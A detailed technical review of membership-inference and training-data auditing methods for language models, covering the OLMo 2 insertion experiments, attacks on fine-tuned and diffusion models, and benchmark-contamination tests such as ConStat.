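In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built a stricter test around OLMo 2, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), which publishes their training data. They matched members and non-members on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality, and discarded non-members that overlapped heavily with the training data. A classifier based on word counts then did no better than chance (AUC 0.50). The best of fifteen attacks that used neither a reference model nor labelled examples had an average AUC of 0.68 across models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. This attack, one of the simplest, compares a text's loss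 with its length after file compression.

Even that success came in large part from collections of mathematics problems, on which the better attacks averaged an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.59 on everything else. When Shi and colleagues drew the members at random instead of matching them, some AUCs rose and others fell, by up to 0.42. On one collection of mathematical web pages, the AUC of the plain loss rose by 0.29 and that of the compression method fell by 0.31, so a badly matched test set can also hide a real signal.

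### The argument that membership inference cannot prove training

A good test set shows how well an attack works on average. Someone who wants to convince a judge that a company trained on a particular text needs more than that, according to Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. Their argument has four steps:

1. To be convincing, the accuser must show that the test has a low false-positive rate.
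2. This rate concerns one text and many possible models. Imagine that the developer collected the text and then flipped a coin to decide whether to delete it before training. The false-positive rate is the chance that the test flags a model trained after the deletion.
3. Estimating this chance means training such models. An outsider doesn't know the rest of the data or the exact recipe, and training a large model even once costs too much.
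4. The available substitutes for these models estimate some other quantity.

Most of the paper defends the fourth step. The usual substitute keeps the model fixed and counts false alarms on other texts that it was certainly not trained on, which can miss false alarms on the text in question. Suppose that, through some quirk of training, half of the models trained without a text have a loss of 0 on it and the rest have a loss of 1, while all of them have a loss of 1 on other unseen texts. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 would give no false alarms on the other texts, but it would wrongly flag this one for half of the models.

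Another substitute is to compare a published text with drafts that the author never released. But publishing a text changes what other people write, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list, and a developer removed every excerpt of her books from its training data. The model would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", because reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles also use the name. A fair comparison would require replacing the name in those texts too and retraining the model.

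Their main remedy is to make the random choice in advance. Before publishing, the owner draws a string $x$ at random from a large set $\mathcal{X}$, such as all nine-digit numbers, and hides it in the page. Later the owner ranks all the possible strings by their loss under the model and claims training if the published one is among the $k$ lowest. If the model did not train on the string, then

$$\text{false-positive rate} \le \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

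where $|\mathcal{X}|$ is the number of possible strings. The proof takes one line. Whatever the model is like, at most $k$ strings can occupy the lowest $k$ places, so a string drawn at random, independently of the model, lands there with a probability of at most $k/|\mathcal{X}|$. Nobody has to train a second model, because the strings that the owner did not draw take its place. The string should be meaningless and out of readers' sight, so that nobody quotes it elsewhere.

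Zhang and colleagues also accept the extraction of a long, unpredictable passage from the model, and watermarks, which use a random key to nudge word choice throughout a text. In most disputes, the author's unmarked text is already in circulation, so random strings and watermarks don't help.

The argument is convincing when an outsider studies a closed model. But its third step fails if the developer has published everything and someone can afford to repeat part of the training.

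### One document from each pair

AI2 trained the smallest OLMo 2 model, with about a billion parameters, on 4 trillion tokens and then on 50 billion tokens of selected data in a second stage called mid-training. During mid-training, the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, fell steadily to zero. AI2 released the data, the code, the model from just before mid-training, and three finished mid-training runs. The runs differ in their random seed, which fixes the order of the data.

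Banaei and colleagues reconstructed the data order of one of these runs and repeated that stage of training. They replaced 0.135% of the tokens with documents they had chosen and kept the rest of the text in its place. Their new model is the target. AI2's run is the reference, and it comes very close to the counterfactual model.

Most of the documents were arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. Banaei and colleagues sorted the candidates from each source by length and by how well the model predicted them before the stage began, then paired neighbouring documents. They chose one document at random from each of the 7,814 pairs to include in the training data and held out the other. Any differences in difficulty, subject or date between members and non-members in the main comparison are therefore due to chance.

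The main results use 4,832 pairs of new documents, with one copy of each inserted document. To check that they were new, the researchers searched all the released pretraining and mid-training data for shared passages of 40 words or more and replaced 156 candidates. Shorter overlaps and paraphrases may remain.

For a document $d$, let $L(d)$ be its average log-likelihood per token. Its *gain* is the reference ratio with AI2's run as the reference:

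$$\tau(d) = L_{\text{target}}(d) - L_{\text{reference}}(d)$$

The gain of an inserted document also includes whatever the model learned from the other inserted documents. The held-out partner gives an estimate of that part, so the *within-pair effect* subtracts it and averages over all $N$ pairs. If $a_i$ is the inserted document of pair $i$ and $b_i$ is its partner, then

$$\text{within-pair effect} = \frac{\bigl(\tau(a_1) - \tau(b_1)\bigr) + \dots + \bigl(\tau(a_N) - \tau(b_N)\bigr)}{N}$$

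The result was 0.0221 nats per token, so training on a document once raised the probability of each of its tokens by about 2% on average. The inserted document had the higher gain in 85.4% of pairs. To test whether chance could explain the result, Banaei and colleagues randomly reversed the sign of each pair's difference, as if the coins had landed differently. None of 100,000 repetitions gave an average as high as the real one, which was 40 standard deviations from zero.

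A small group of pairs shows why the matching mattered. The inserted text in these pairs came from a paper's LaTeX source, the code used to typeset it, while the held-out text came from a PDF. AI2's run had trained on neither, but its loss alone separated the two kinds of text with an AUC of 0.84. Without a reference model, the researchers could have mistaken this difference in format for membership, and they left these pairs out of their pooled results.

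### Four levels of access to a reference

The experiment also shows how much weaker a test becomes when the auditor has a worse reference, or none. The table uses the 4,832 main pairs. Its last column gives the number of matched pairs an auditor needs to detect training on a collection 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

| Reference | AUC | Members caught at 1% false positives | Pairs needed for a collection |
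|---|---|---|---|
| None (seven scores) | 0.517–0.566 | 1.2–1.6% | not reported |
| Published checkpoint from before the stage | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |
| AI2's run with another seed | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
| AI2's run with the same seed | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |

The scores without a reference include the plain loss, the compression method and Min-K%, which averages the log-probabilities of the least likely tokens in a text. The best of them takes the log-probability of each token and subtracts the average expected under the model's own predictions. All of them mostly measure difficulty, so matching the pairs on difficulty removes most of what they measure. The compression method had an AUC of 0.517 here, compared with 0.63 for the OLMo 2 model of the same size in *OLMo-Detect*. Shi and colleagues did not match their texts on difficulty, and some of their members occurred several times in the training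 data.

It may be possible to estimate difficulty without a second model. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (Rita, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) replaced a reference model's scores with the target image classifier's own scores on similar pictures. These pictures had to be close to the one being tested, but not so close that training on it had raised their scores too. This method closed much of the gap to attacks with reference models. Results on text are weaker so far. In *OLMo-Detect*, an attack that compares a text with slightly altered versions of itself averaged an AUC of 0.59.

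The published checkpoint is a poor reference because the target's gain over it also includes the uneven effect of 50 billion other tokens.

The run with another seed had 92% of the exact counterfactual's advantage over guessing. On documents that neither of AI2's two runs had seen, the runs differed by 0.0001 nats per token on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0075. This variation accounts for only about 12% of the variance in the within-pair differences. An auditor who retrains the model therefore gains little from reproducing the exact data order.

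This result is encouraging for auditors, but two features of the experiment made it more likely. The second run used AI2's exact data mixture, which an outsider would usually have to guess. Both runs also started from the same model, already trained on 4 trillion tokens, so they could diverge only during the last 1% or so of training. Two models that start from different random weights could differ much more.

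### Too little evidence in one document, enough in thirteen

Even the exact counterfactual identified few members, because the gains of held-out documents varied so much. These gains averaged 0.0243, with a standard deviation of 0.0286. Training on a document added 0.0221 to its gain, about three quarters of that standard deviation. To keep false positives at 1%, the threshold has to be above the gains of 99% of held-out documents, which on a bell curve is 2.3 standard deviations above their average. If the gains of members and non-members both followed bell curves of this width, about 6% of members would exceed the threshold. The actual figure was 3.8%, partly because the bell curve is only an approximation and partly because held-out arXiv papers had unusually high gains and set the threshold for every other kind of document.

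An auditor with suitable non-members from each source can set a separate threshold for each source. This raised the average share of members caught to 16.5%. The share varied widely by source, at 52% for Stack Exchange posts and 5.5% for full arXiv papers. Training affected the two about equally on average, but the gains varied more among the papers.

Dividing each document's gain by an estimate of the noise from its individual tokens also helped. With this correction, a single threshold caught 8.8% of members and separate thresholds caught 31.4%. On arXiv papers, the AUC rose from 0.587 with the first 16 tokens to 0.726 with the first 4,096, but the rest of the paper added almost nothing. Most of the variation is between papers, so reading more of one paper doesn't average it away.

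Banaei and colleagues also tried to compile a list of members in which no more than 5% of the entries should be wrong on average. With a single comparison group for all sources, the plain reference ratio identified no documents, even when half the candidates were members. The version corrected for token noise identified about 54 of the 4,832.

A collection is easier because the variation between documents averages out. The within-pair differences had a mean of 0.0221 and a standard deviation of 0.0309. The ratio of the two, $d_z$, is 0.71. The average of $n$ pairs varies less than a single pair by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so the number of pairs needed is roughly

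$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{d_z}\right)^2$$

The first number in the numerator sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the second the detection rate at 80%. For $d_z = 0.71$ this gives 12.3, which rounds up to 13 pairs. When the researchers repeatedly drew 13 pairs from their data, the test detected training 81% of the time. With the published checkpoint as the reference, $d_z$ was 0.27, so that test needs 87 pairs.

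Earlier work had suggested something similar. In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) combined weak paragraph scores into scores for documents and collections. They concluded that membership inference works on language models only when the auditor tests many documents together.

Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, give error guarantees for all three tasks: judging one document, judging a collection, and listing the suspicious documents in it. They compare the documents' scores with those of known non-members. The guarantees hold only if the non-members are *exchangeable* with the documents under suspicion, meaning that the two groups' scores would be indistinguishable if the model had trained on none of these documents.

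This condition is hard to meet. In one of their four case studies, the presumed members are 105 books from 2021 or earlier and the non-members are 60 books from 2023. Das and colleagues had already warned that this set probably shares the faults of a similar one, on which their word-count classifier reached an AUC of 91.4%. A positive result in this case study could therefore reflect the age of the books. Another case study is safer because it uses arXiv papers that the creators of a public training set had split into training and held-out parts.

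### Spillover between documents

The need for exchangeable non-members is clearest in what happened to the documents that Banaei and colleagues never inserted. Their gains should be near zero if training affects only the texts in the training data. Instead, they were positive for every source:

| Source | Average gain of held-out documents | Additional gain from training on the document |
|---|---|---|
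| arXiv papers | 0.0421 | 0.0232 |
| Wikipedia pages | 0.0107 | 0.018 |
| Stack Exchange posts | 0.0066 | 0.025 |

An inserted arXiv paper thus gained about 0.065, and nearly two thirds of that gain would have appeared without training on the paper. An auditor who compared the two models only on inserted papers would have overestimated the effect of membership almost threefold.

The most likely cause is that the other inserted papers made the model better at predicting papers in general, since about 90% of the inserted tokens came from arXiv. A pool of arXiv papers that had no part in the pairing gained 0.0440, so the result doesn't depend on how the researchers chose the partners. But among the other sources, those with more inserted tokens did not consistently show more spillover. The two runs also used different computing set-ups, including different numbers of processors and different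 software for one part of the model, which may have contributed.

Testing more documents does not fix this error. Banaei and colleagues compared 13 arXiv papers with Stack Exchange posts, none of which the target was trained on. The test flagged the papers as members in more than 99.9% of trials. On average, the papers' gains were 0.0355 higher than the posts', which is more than the effect of training on a paper. As the collection grows, the random variation shrinks but this difference stays, so statistical confidence in the wrong answer increases.

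This supports Zhang and colleagues' warning about judging false positives from other texts. Here, both documents in a pair come from the same source and a coin flip decided which one to insert, so spillover cancels on average. In a copyright dispute, the documents weren't chosen at random, so the accuser has to argue that the non-members are similar enough to the members.

Documents that share wording with a member are even harder to judge. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that attacks often flag unseen examples that closely resemble a member. They concluded that an attack can identify a group of similar examples that the model has memorised, but not which of them was in the training data.

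Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, measured this for news articles, which often appear on several websites in slightly different versions. They fine-tuned 128 copies of a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, separately varying whether the training data contained an article and whether it contained a near-copy. They set the likelihood ratio attack to a false-positive rate of 1%, using models that had trained on neither. When a model had trained on a near-copy but not the article itself, the attack flagged the article as training data 99.7% of the time.

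Removing near-copies with a standard filter and training again did not solve the problem, because the filter missed looser copies. At a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, a test using the loss still wrongly flagged more than 90% of the articles that had such copies. At the same setting, it flagged only 10% of the articles that had paraphrases in different words, so most of the effect in that experiment came from shared wording. The spillover between arXiv papers, by contrast, occurred between separate papers and was much smaller for each document.

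An auditor can distinguish the exact text from its near-copies by using a reference model that has also trained on the near-copies. Liu and colleagues identified the exact passage almost perfectly this way in a test on Wikipedia passages. But the auditor has to know which near-copies were in the target model's training data.

### Repeats, forgetting and post-training

Web data often contains the same document several times, so Banaei and colleagues inserted some arXiv papers more than once:

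| Copies | Within-pair effect | Members caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.0802 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.1593 | 79% |

The effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies, up to the maximum of 32. The test began to catch most members between four and eight copies. The percentages for repeated papers are rough, because there were only about 100 pairs at each level and one or two held-out papers determined the threshold. Even with eight copies, only 13% of flags would still be correct if members made up 0.2% of the candidates.

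The researchers studied forgetting using copies of each run saved every 1,000 training steps. A document's effect was near zero until its insertion, then jumped, and then faded. The finished model alone showed no sign of forgetting over tens of billions of tokens, since documents from early in the stage had nearly the same effect as documents from late in it.

For documents inserted in the first 4,000 steps, the effect peaked at 0.0843, and only 21% of it was left at the end. For those inserted after step 20,000, it peaked at 0.0217, and 82% was left. The final effect was about 0.018 in both cases. Early documents had a larger effect at first because the learning rate was higher, but the model had longer to forget them. These two influences nearly cancelled under this schedule, but they might not under another. The effect probably shrank by more than these figures show, because the first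 copy of the model was saved about 500 steps after the insertion on average, when some forgetting had already happened.

Before releasing a model, companies usually train it further after this stage to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Banaei and colleagues trained both models with AI2's full recipe for this, first on example answers, then on preferences between answers, and finally on tasks with automatically checked results. At the point corresponding to AI2's released model, 89% of the average within-pair effect remained.

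The evidence became noisier. The AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697, and $d_z$ fell to 0.55, so by the formula above a collection test would need about 21 pairs instead of 13. The differences for individual pairs before and after this training correlated at only 0.32, which means many of the documents that stood out before no longer did. These figures also assume a reference model that went through the same later training, with the same data and seeds, and an outsider would seldom have one.

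### One small model and thousands of documents at once

These measurements come from one model with a billion parameters and one training stage, in which the learning rate fell to zero, because repeating the earlier training on 4 trillion tokens was too expensive. The number of pairs needed for a collection could therefore be quite different for a larger model, or for documents from the main part of training. Banaei and colleagues specified only the reference ratio score in advance, and added the collection tests, the correction for token noise and the study of forgetting later. They also placed the inserted documents at the start of the blocks in which the model reads its data, and scored them in the same blocks, which probably made detection easier than for ordinary training text.

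Inserting 7,814 documents together probably had the opposite effect. It caused the spillover, which was uneven and so scattered the gains of the held-out documents far more than a change of seed did. If the two runs had differed by a single document, most of this scatter would have been absent and the document might have been easier to identify. The 3.8% is therefore not an upper limit on what a perfect reference could achieve for one document. It is more relevant to a developer who took thousands of papers from the same source, though the scatter will then depend on what else the developer took.

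## Fine-tuned language models judged against their own base model

Fine-tuning looks like the easy case for comparing a model with a reference model. Many developers start from a base model that anyone can download, so an auditor can often use it as a closely matched reference. If the fine-tuning data is private, the base model almost certainly didn't train on it. The published checkpoint of OLMo 2 was a weak reference because 50 billion tokens of other data separated it from the target, but a fine-tune may add only a few thousand documents. Developers also often train on these documents several times, which makes each one easier to detect.

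### Counting only the tokens the model gets wrong

The simplest test averages the reference ratio over all the tokens of a text. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, argue that this average dilutes the evidence, because fine-tuning changes little at tokens that both models already predict well. Their method, EZ-MIA, uses only the target's errors:

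1. Run the text once through the target and once through the base model, and record the probability that each gives to every token of the text.
2. For each token, compute the change $\delta = \ln p_{\text{target}} - \ln p_{\text{base}}$.
3. Keep only the tokens that the target predicts wrongly, meaning that it gives some other token a higher probability.
4. Add up the rises among these tokens to get $P$, and the sizes of the falls to get $N$.
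5. Compute the score $P/N$ and flag the text as a member if the score exceeds a threshold.

Here is the calculation for "The bakery closes early on Tuesdays", with invented probabilities:

| Token | Base model | Target | Target's top prediction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bakery | 0.002 | 0.004 | wrong | +0.69 |
| closes | 0.02 | 0.05 | wrong | +0.92 |
| early | 0.10 | 0.06 | wrong | −0.51 |
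| on | 0.50 | 0.60 | right | not counted |
| Tuesdays | 0.10 | 0.15 | wrong | +0.41 |

The rises add up to 2.02 and the only fall is 0.51, so the score is 2.02 / 0.51, or about 4. A score of 1 would mean that the rises and falls are equal. Dividing instead of subtracting keeps texts with rare words from scoring high just because their probabilities change more in both directions.

Errors are the focus because a training step raises the correct token's logit in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. This factor is 0.05 for a token with a probability of 0.95 and 0.98 for a token with a probability of 0.02. In a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, the correct token had moved up the target's ranking at 69% of the errors in members and 52% of those in non-members, compared with 32% and 28% at correctly predicted tokens.

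The choice of tokens seems to matter more than the ratio. On a larger GPT-2 model, the score had an AUC of 0.895 when computed from errors and 0.797 when computed from correct predictions. The share of errors at which the probability rose did slightly better than the ratio, with an AUC of 0.904.

### What EZ-MIA caught

Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned models on 10,000 passages of 128 tokens each from Wikipedia (WikiText) or from one of two news collections (AG News and XSum). They trained all 124 million parameters of GPT-2. For the much larger GPT-J and Llama-2, they used LoRA, a less compute-intensive method that freezes the original parameters and trains small added matrices. Each model went through its data three times.

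They compared EZ-MIA with the plain reference ratio and with SPV-MIA, an attack that trains its own reference model, from Fu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Large Language Models via Self-prompt Calibration*. The table gives the share of members caught:

| Target and data | EZ-MIA, 0.1% false positives | EZ-MIA, 1% | SPV-MIA, 1% | Plain ratio, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
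| GPT-2, WikiText | 14.0% | 66.3% | 17.5% | 5.2% |
| GPT-2, AG News | 9.8% | 39.4% | 18.1% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2, XSum | 33.1% | 82.6% | 31.4% | 14.7% |
| Llama-2, WikiText | 2.0% | 9.4% | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| Llama-2, AG News | 14.6% | 46.7% | 15.8% | 3.8% |
| Llama-2, XSum | 4.3% | 17.6% | 5.3% | 5.5% |

EZ-MIA also takes much less compute. It needs two forward passes per text, compared with about 42 for SPV-MIA, which must also train a model, and about 101 for the neighbourhood comparison of Mattern and colleagues.

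These rates are far higher than those for text that a model saw once during its main training, but many flags would still be wrong if members were rare. If 1% of candidates were members, about 40% of the flags in the first row would be correct at a false-positive rate of 1%. Results on other data were weaker. On emails from the energy company Enron, EZ-MIA had AUCs of 0.72 to 0.89 on four models but caught only 1.7% to 3.4% of members at the same false-positive rate. In a separate test on XSum, many of its false alarms were short texts that the base model happened to predict badly.

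Training GPT-2 with LoRA instead of training all its weights reduced the share of members detected on XSum, at a 1% false positive rate, from 82.6% to 1.5%. For Llama-2, the share fell from 99.0% to 17.6%. The researchers used the same learning rate for both methods, but developers usually choose a higher one for LoRA, so members might be easier to detect in LoRA models in real use than these figures suggest.

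### Diffusion language models and the need for the exact base

Diffusion language models generate text by filling in masked tokens, using the context on both sides, and can fill in many at once. An auditor can therefore choose which tokens to test. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Diffusion Language Models* (2026) introduces SAMA, an attack that masks random sets of tokens and compares how well the fine-tuned model and its base model restore them.

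Jun and No (2026), in *JUMP*, choose which tokens to mask more carefully. The auditor runs the text through the base model once to pick the 64 tokens that model is likely to be least able to restore. The auditor then masks all 64 together, runs the text through both models once, and averages the differences in log-probability. Before averaging, the auditor caps the size of each difference at the equivalent of a 1.5-fold change in probability, so that a few extreme tokens cannot dominate the result.

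Jun and No fine-tuned two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, on 1,000 documents from each of six sources. JUMP had an average AUC of 0.902 on LLaDA and 0.942 on Dream, compared with 0.819 and 0.851 for SAMA. It needs three passes per text, while SAMA needs 32. Without the limit on extreme tokens, JUMP's AUC on LLaDA was only 0.817. The AUC also depended on the amount of fine-tuning. On LLaDA it was 0.526, barely better than guessing, after one pass through the fine-tuning data and 0.732 after two.

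These results depend on having the right base model. When Jun and No scored the LLaDA targets against the developer's instruction-tuned version instead of the exact base, the AUC fell from 0.902 to 0.695. With a smaller distilled version it was 0.605. The reason is simple arithmetic. For any other reference,

$$\ln p_{\text{target}} - \ln p_{\text{other}} = (\ln p_{\text{target}} - \ln p_{\text{base}}) + (\ln p_{\text{base}} - \ln p_{\text{other}})$$

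and the last bracket has nothing to do with the fine-tuning. EZ-MIA tolerated a wrong reference better. Its AUC of 0.895 fell to 0.864 with a copy of the base model fine-tuned on unrelated Wikipedia text, and to 0.789 with a smaller relative of GPT-2.

### Style and subject in the difference

Ilić and colleagues write that the difference from the base model isolates the effect of training on the target's dataset. That is reasonable for the dataset as a whole, but a membership test asks about a single text. The base model trained on neither the text nor the rest of the fine-tuning data, so the difference also includes whatever the target learned about the subject, style and format of that data. Their own derivation allows for this by splitting the change at each token into two parts:

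$$\delta_t = M_t + G_t$$

$M_t$ comes from training on the text itself, and $G_t$ comes from training on the other texts. If the model was not trained on the text, only $G_t$ remains. This remainder is the spillover that Banaei and colleagues measured in OLMo 2, and using the base model as the reference does not remove it.

In Jun and No's most heavily trained LLaDA models, the average loss on non-members was 0.10 lower than under the base model, and the average loss on members was 0.085 lower than on non-members. If the base model had the same average loss on both groups, more than half of the improvement on members would have happened without training on them.

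Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, provide more direct evidence because they used the spillover as a signal. They tested whether an auditor could tell if a model's fine-tuning data included a particular person's writing, using only other texts by that person. They fine-tuned a small language model on texts from some authors and not others, and held back 10% of each author's texts. For each author, they averaged the reference ratio over the held-back texts, with the base model as reference.

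None of the scored texts were in the training data, but the ratio still distinguished authors whose other writing was in it from authors with no writing in it. The AUC was 0.88 for Enron emails, 0.66 for news websites and 0.56 for Reddit comments. With only one email per sender, it was 0.73. An auditor who took a high score as evidence that the email itself was in the training data would have wrongly accused the developer of using it.

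The effect was largest where authors were distinctive and supplied much of the data. The Enron collection had only 136 senders, whose emails contain names and signatures. Adding the same ten-token phrase to all of a Reddit user's comments raised the AUC from 0.56 to 0.65. Some of the effect on news came from exact copies of articles, and removing duplicates reduced the news AUC from 0.66 to 0.59. This sensitivity to subject is a confound here, although it is useful to investigators who want to find out what an unknown fine-tune was about.

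### References that know the subject

An auditor could try to remove much of this confound by fine-tuning the base model on similar data, to make a reference that has learned the subject and style but not the particular texts. But as Fu and colleagues point out, fine-tuning data is often private and the available substitutes may not match it. In their tests, the attack got steadily worse as the reference's data became less like the target's.

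SPV-MIA aims to fix this mismatch by using the target itself to generate the reference model's training data. The auditor prompts the target with short pieces of public text, collects 10,000 generated passages, and fine-tunes a copy of the base model on them. The attack then checks whether a text is more probable than slightly altered versions of itself, and whether the difference is larger under the target than under the new reference. Each text has ten pairs of altered versions plus the original, so it takes 21 passes through each model, for the total of 42.

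Fu and colleagues reported an average AUC of 0.92 across four models and three datasets, compared with 0.70 for the plain ratio with the base model. Most of the gain came from the new reference. On the two models they checked, removing the new reference lowered the AUC to about 0.65, while removing the altered versions left it between 0.86 and 0.92.

Later tests found smaller benefits. Ilić and colleagues ran the published code on models trained for three passes instead of ten and got an average AUC of 0.84. When they gave EZ-MIA a reference trained on the target's output, its AUC was 0.891, no better than the 0.895 with the base model. One possible weakness is that the target may reproduce memorised training data when prompted, so the reference learns from texts it should not have seen.

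*In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Lu, Chi and colleagues, 2025) makes a cleaner comparison. It tests the reference ratio on three models and three datasets, using as the reference either the base model or a copy fine-tuned on held-out data from the same dataset. The fine-tuned reference, which had learned the dataset's subject, ranked members above non-members more reliably in all nine cases, raising the AUC by 0.02 to 0.08. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it identified more members on two of the datasets but fewer on the third, a collection of medical questions and answers.

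Lu and colleagues also developed a method that needs no reference model. It relies on the fact that further training on an example reduces the loss less if the model has already trained on that example. They confirmed this by training a fine-tuned model a little further on a mixture of members and non-members. The loss fell by 0.125 on members and by 0.368 on non-members.

An auditor who can't train the target model can imitate a training step by putting a helpful example before the question in the prompt. The auditor then measures how much more probable the known answer becomes. The example can be a similar question from a public dataset, or the same question with some words of its answer masked. If even the largest improvement across several examples is small, the text was probably in the training data. The improvement from a prompt was only moderately correlated with the improvement from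 a real training step (a rank correlation of 0.55, where 1 is a perfect match).

On a three-billion-parameter Llama model tuned to follow instructions, the version with masked or reworded answers had AUCs of 0.94 to 0.97, compared with 0.80 to 0.93 for the ratio with the base model. It did worse on Pythia, which is less able to learn from examples in a prompt. On news summaries, it identified 14% of Pythia's members at a false-positive rate of 1%, while SPV-MIA identified 53%.

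The confound probably remains without a reference model. A target model that has learned a subject thoroughly should also gain less from a helpful example on it, whether or not it trained on the text in question.

### What a random split cancels

All these comparisons have spillover, so the published error rates depend on where the non-members came from. Randomly dividing one dataset into members and non-members cancels the spillover on average, as the coin flips did in the OLMo 2 experiment.

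All four studies of document membership followed this design closely. Lu and colleagues trained on 80% of each dataset and took the non-members from the rest. A classifier that used only the words of a text had an AUC between 0.49 and 0.54, so members and non-members did not differ noticeably in wording. Ilić and colleagues took both groups from the training portion of the same dataset, and Fu and colleagues used separate parts of one dataset, but neither team reports such a check.

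Jun and No took members from the training portion and non-members from the test portion of MIMIR, a benchmark by Duan and colleagues, and confirmed that no document was in both. They also used the non-members for early stopping, keeping the version of the model with the lowest loss on them. This makes the target model's loss on non-members slightly lower and so closer to its loss on members, which is more likely to have understated the attack's performance than overstated it.

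Style and subject are therefore unlikely to explain the high AUCs in these studies. But the split cancels only their average effect. Some texts benefit more than others from what the model learned about the subject, and this variation remains as noise. This is probably why a reference model trained on the same kind of data ranks texts better than the base model does.

The false-positive rates also apply only to candidates that resemble the experiment's non-members, for the same reason that Stack Exchange posts were a poor standard for judging arXiv papers in OLMo 2.

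### Auditing without a random split

Suppose a clinic suspects that a company fine-tuned a model on the clinic's patient letters, and the letters have a much higher reference ratio than medical text from the web. The clinic can conclude that the fine-tuning data probably contained either these letters or something similar, perhaps letters from another clinic that uses the same template, but testing more letters wouldn't show which.

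The clinic could make a stronger case if it had given outsiders only some of its letters, chosen without regard to their content. The letters it kept would serve as non-members with the same style, subject and date. If the shared letters scored clearly higher as a group, the template couldn't explain the difference. A cooperative developer could provide the same kind of evidence by releasing data it had randomly held out from fine-tuning.

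Without either, the auditor may do better to ask whether the developer used any of the clinic's letters, the kind of question Kandpal and colleagues studied. The clinic's general style then becomes part of the evidence. The auditor still needs to compare the clinic with similar clinics whose letters were certainly not in the data, and the result won't show whether any particular patient's letter was used.

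As with LiRA, a low score is weak evidence that the developer did not use a text. EZ-MIA missed 98.5% of the texts used to train the GPT-2 model with LoRA, even though the auditor had the exact base model and training included up to three passes over every text.

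## Benchmark contamination judged by comparing test scores

An auditor can measure how probable a benchmark's questions are under a model, as with any other text, but can also score the model's answers. Most users care more about the score than the probabilities, because they want to know whether a model that gets 80% on a public test would do as well on questions that were not in its training data.

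A high score can reflect ability, training on the questions and answers, or both. A developer can search the training data for the test questions. For example, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares all 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-copies and similar meaning. Outsiders can't do this without the data, and *Position* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that most models have no published figures on the overlap between training and test data.

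An outsider can instead write new questions and see whether the score drops, but the new questions may be harder, and even rewording the old ones can affect the score. In *LastingBench*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rephrase questions about long documents without changing their meaning, and interpreted lower scores as a sign of memorisation. On one dataset, Qwen3-8B fell from 83% to 50%, but Claude 3 Haiku rose from 60% to 70% and Phi-4 from 63% to 80%. Leaked answers can't explain a rise, so rewording must also affect scores in other ways, which may account for part of Qwen's fall. An auditor therefore needs to know how much the score would change for a model that hadn't seen leaked answers.

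### ConStat step by step

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, use reference models to estimate this change. They define contamination by its effect rather than its cause. In their sense, a model is contaminated if it scores higher on a benchmark than its performance on a comparable one would predict. Their test works like this:

1. Choose a comparison benchmark that tests the same skill as the suspect one.
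2. Score the target and a varied set of reference models on both. Dekoninck and colleagues used 20 references and added an imaginary model that guesses at random.
3. Sort the references' scores on each benchmark and pair them by rank, the lowest with the lowest and so on. Draw a smooth curve $H$ through these pairs.
4. Use the curve to convert the target's comparison score into an expected score on the suspect benchmark.
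5. Subtract the expected score from the actual one to get the excess:

$$\delta = S_{\text{suspect}} - H(S_{\text{comparison}})$$

6. Repeat the calculation many times with randomly redrawn questions and reference models. The variation in $\delta$ gives a *p-value*, the chance of an excess at least this large if the target had no real one.

Here is an example with invented scores:

| Model | Comparison benchmark | Suspect benchmark | Expected on suspect benchmark | Excess |
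|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference A | 20% | 30% | | |
| Reference B | 35% | 45% | | |
| Reference C | 50% | 60% | | |
| Reference D | 60% | 68% | | |
| Reference E | 75% | 80% | | |
| Target P | 50% | 74% | 60% | 14 points |
| Target Q | 60% | 68% | 68% | 0 points |

Both targets do worse on the comparison benchmark. Q's drop of 8 points is normal for a model at its level, so it isn't evidence of contamination. P drops by 24 points, of which 10 are normal and 14 are excess.

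The correction can also reveal more contamination than the raw drop suggests. In an example from Dekoninck and colleagues, a model scores 72% on the suspect benchmark and 60% on the comparison, a drop of 12 points. But the suspect benchmark is harder, and the curve predicts a score of 37% on it, so the excess is 35 points.

Small excesses can easily be due to chance. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of 1.6 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 2.2 points, not counting the uncertainty in the curve.

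The meaning of an excess depends on the comparison benchmark. If it contains reworded versions of the same questions, an excess suggests that the model relies on the exact wording. If it contains new questions of the same kind, an excess suggests an advantage limited to the published questions. A different benchmark for the same skill can also reveal an advantage limited to one test's format.

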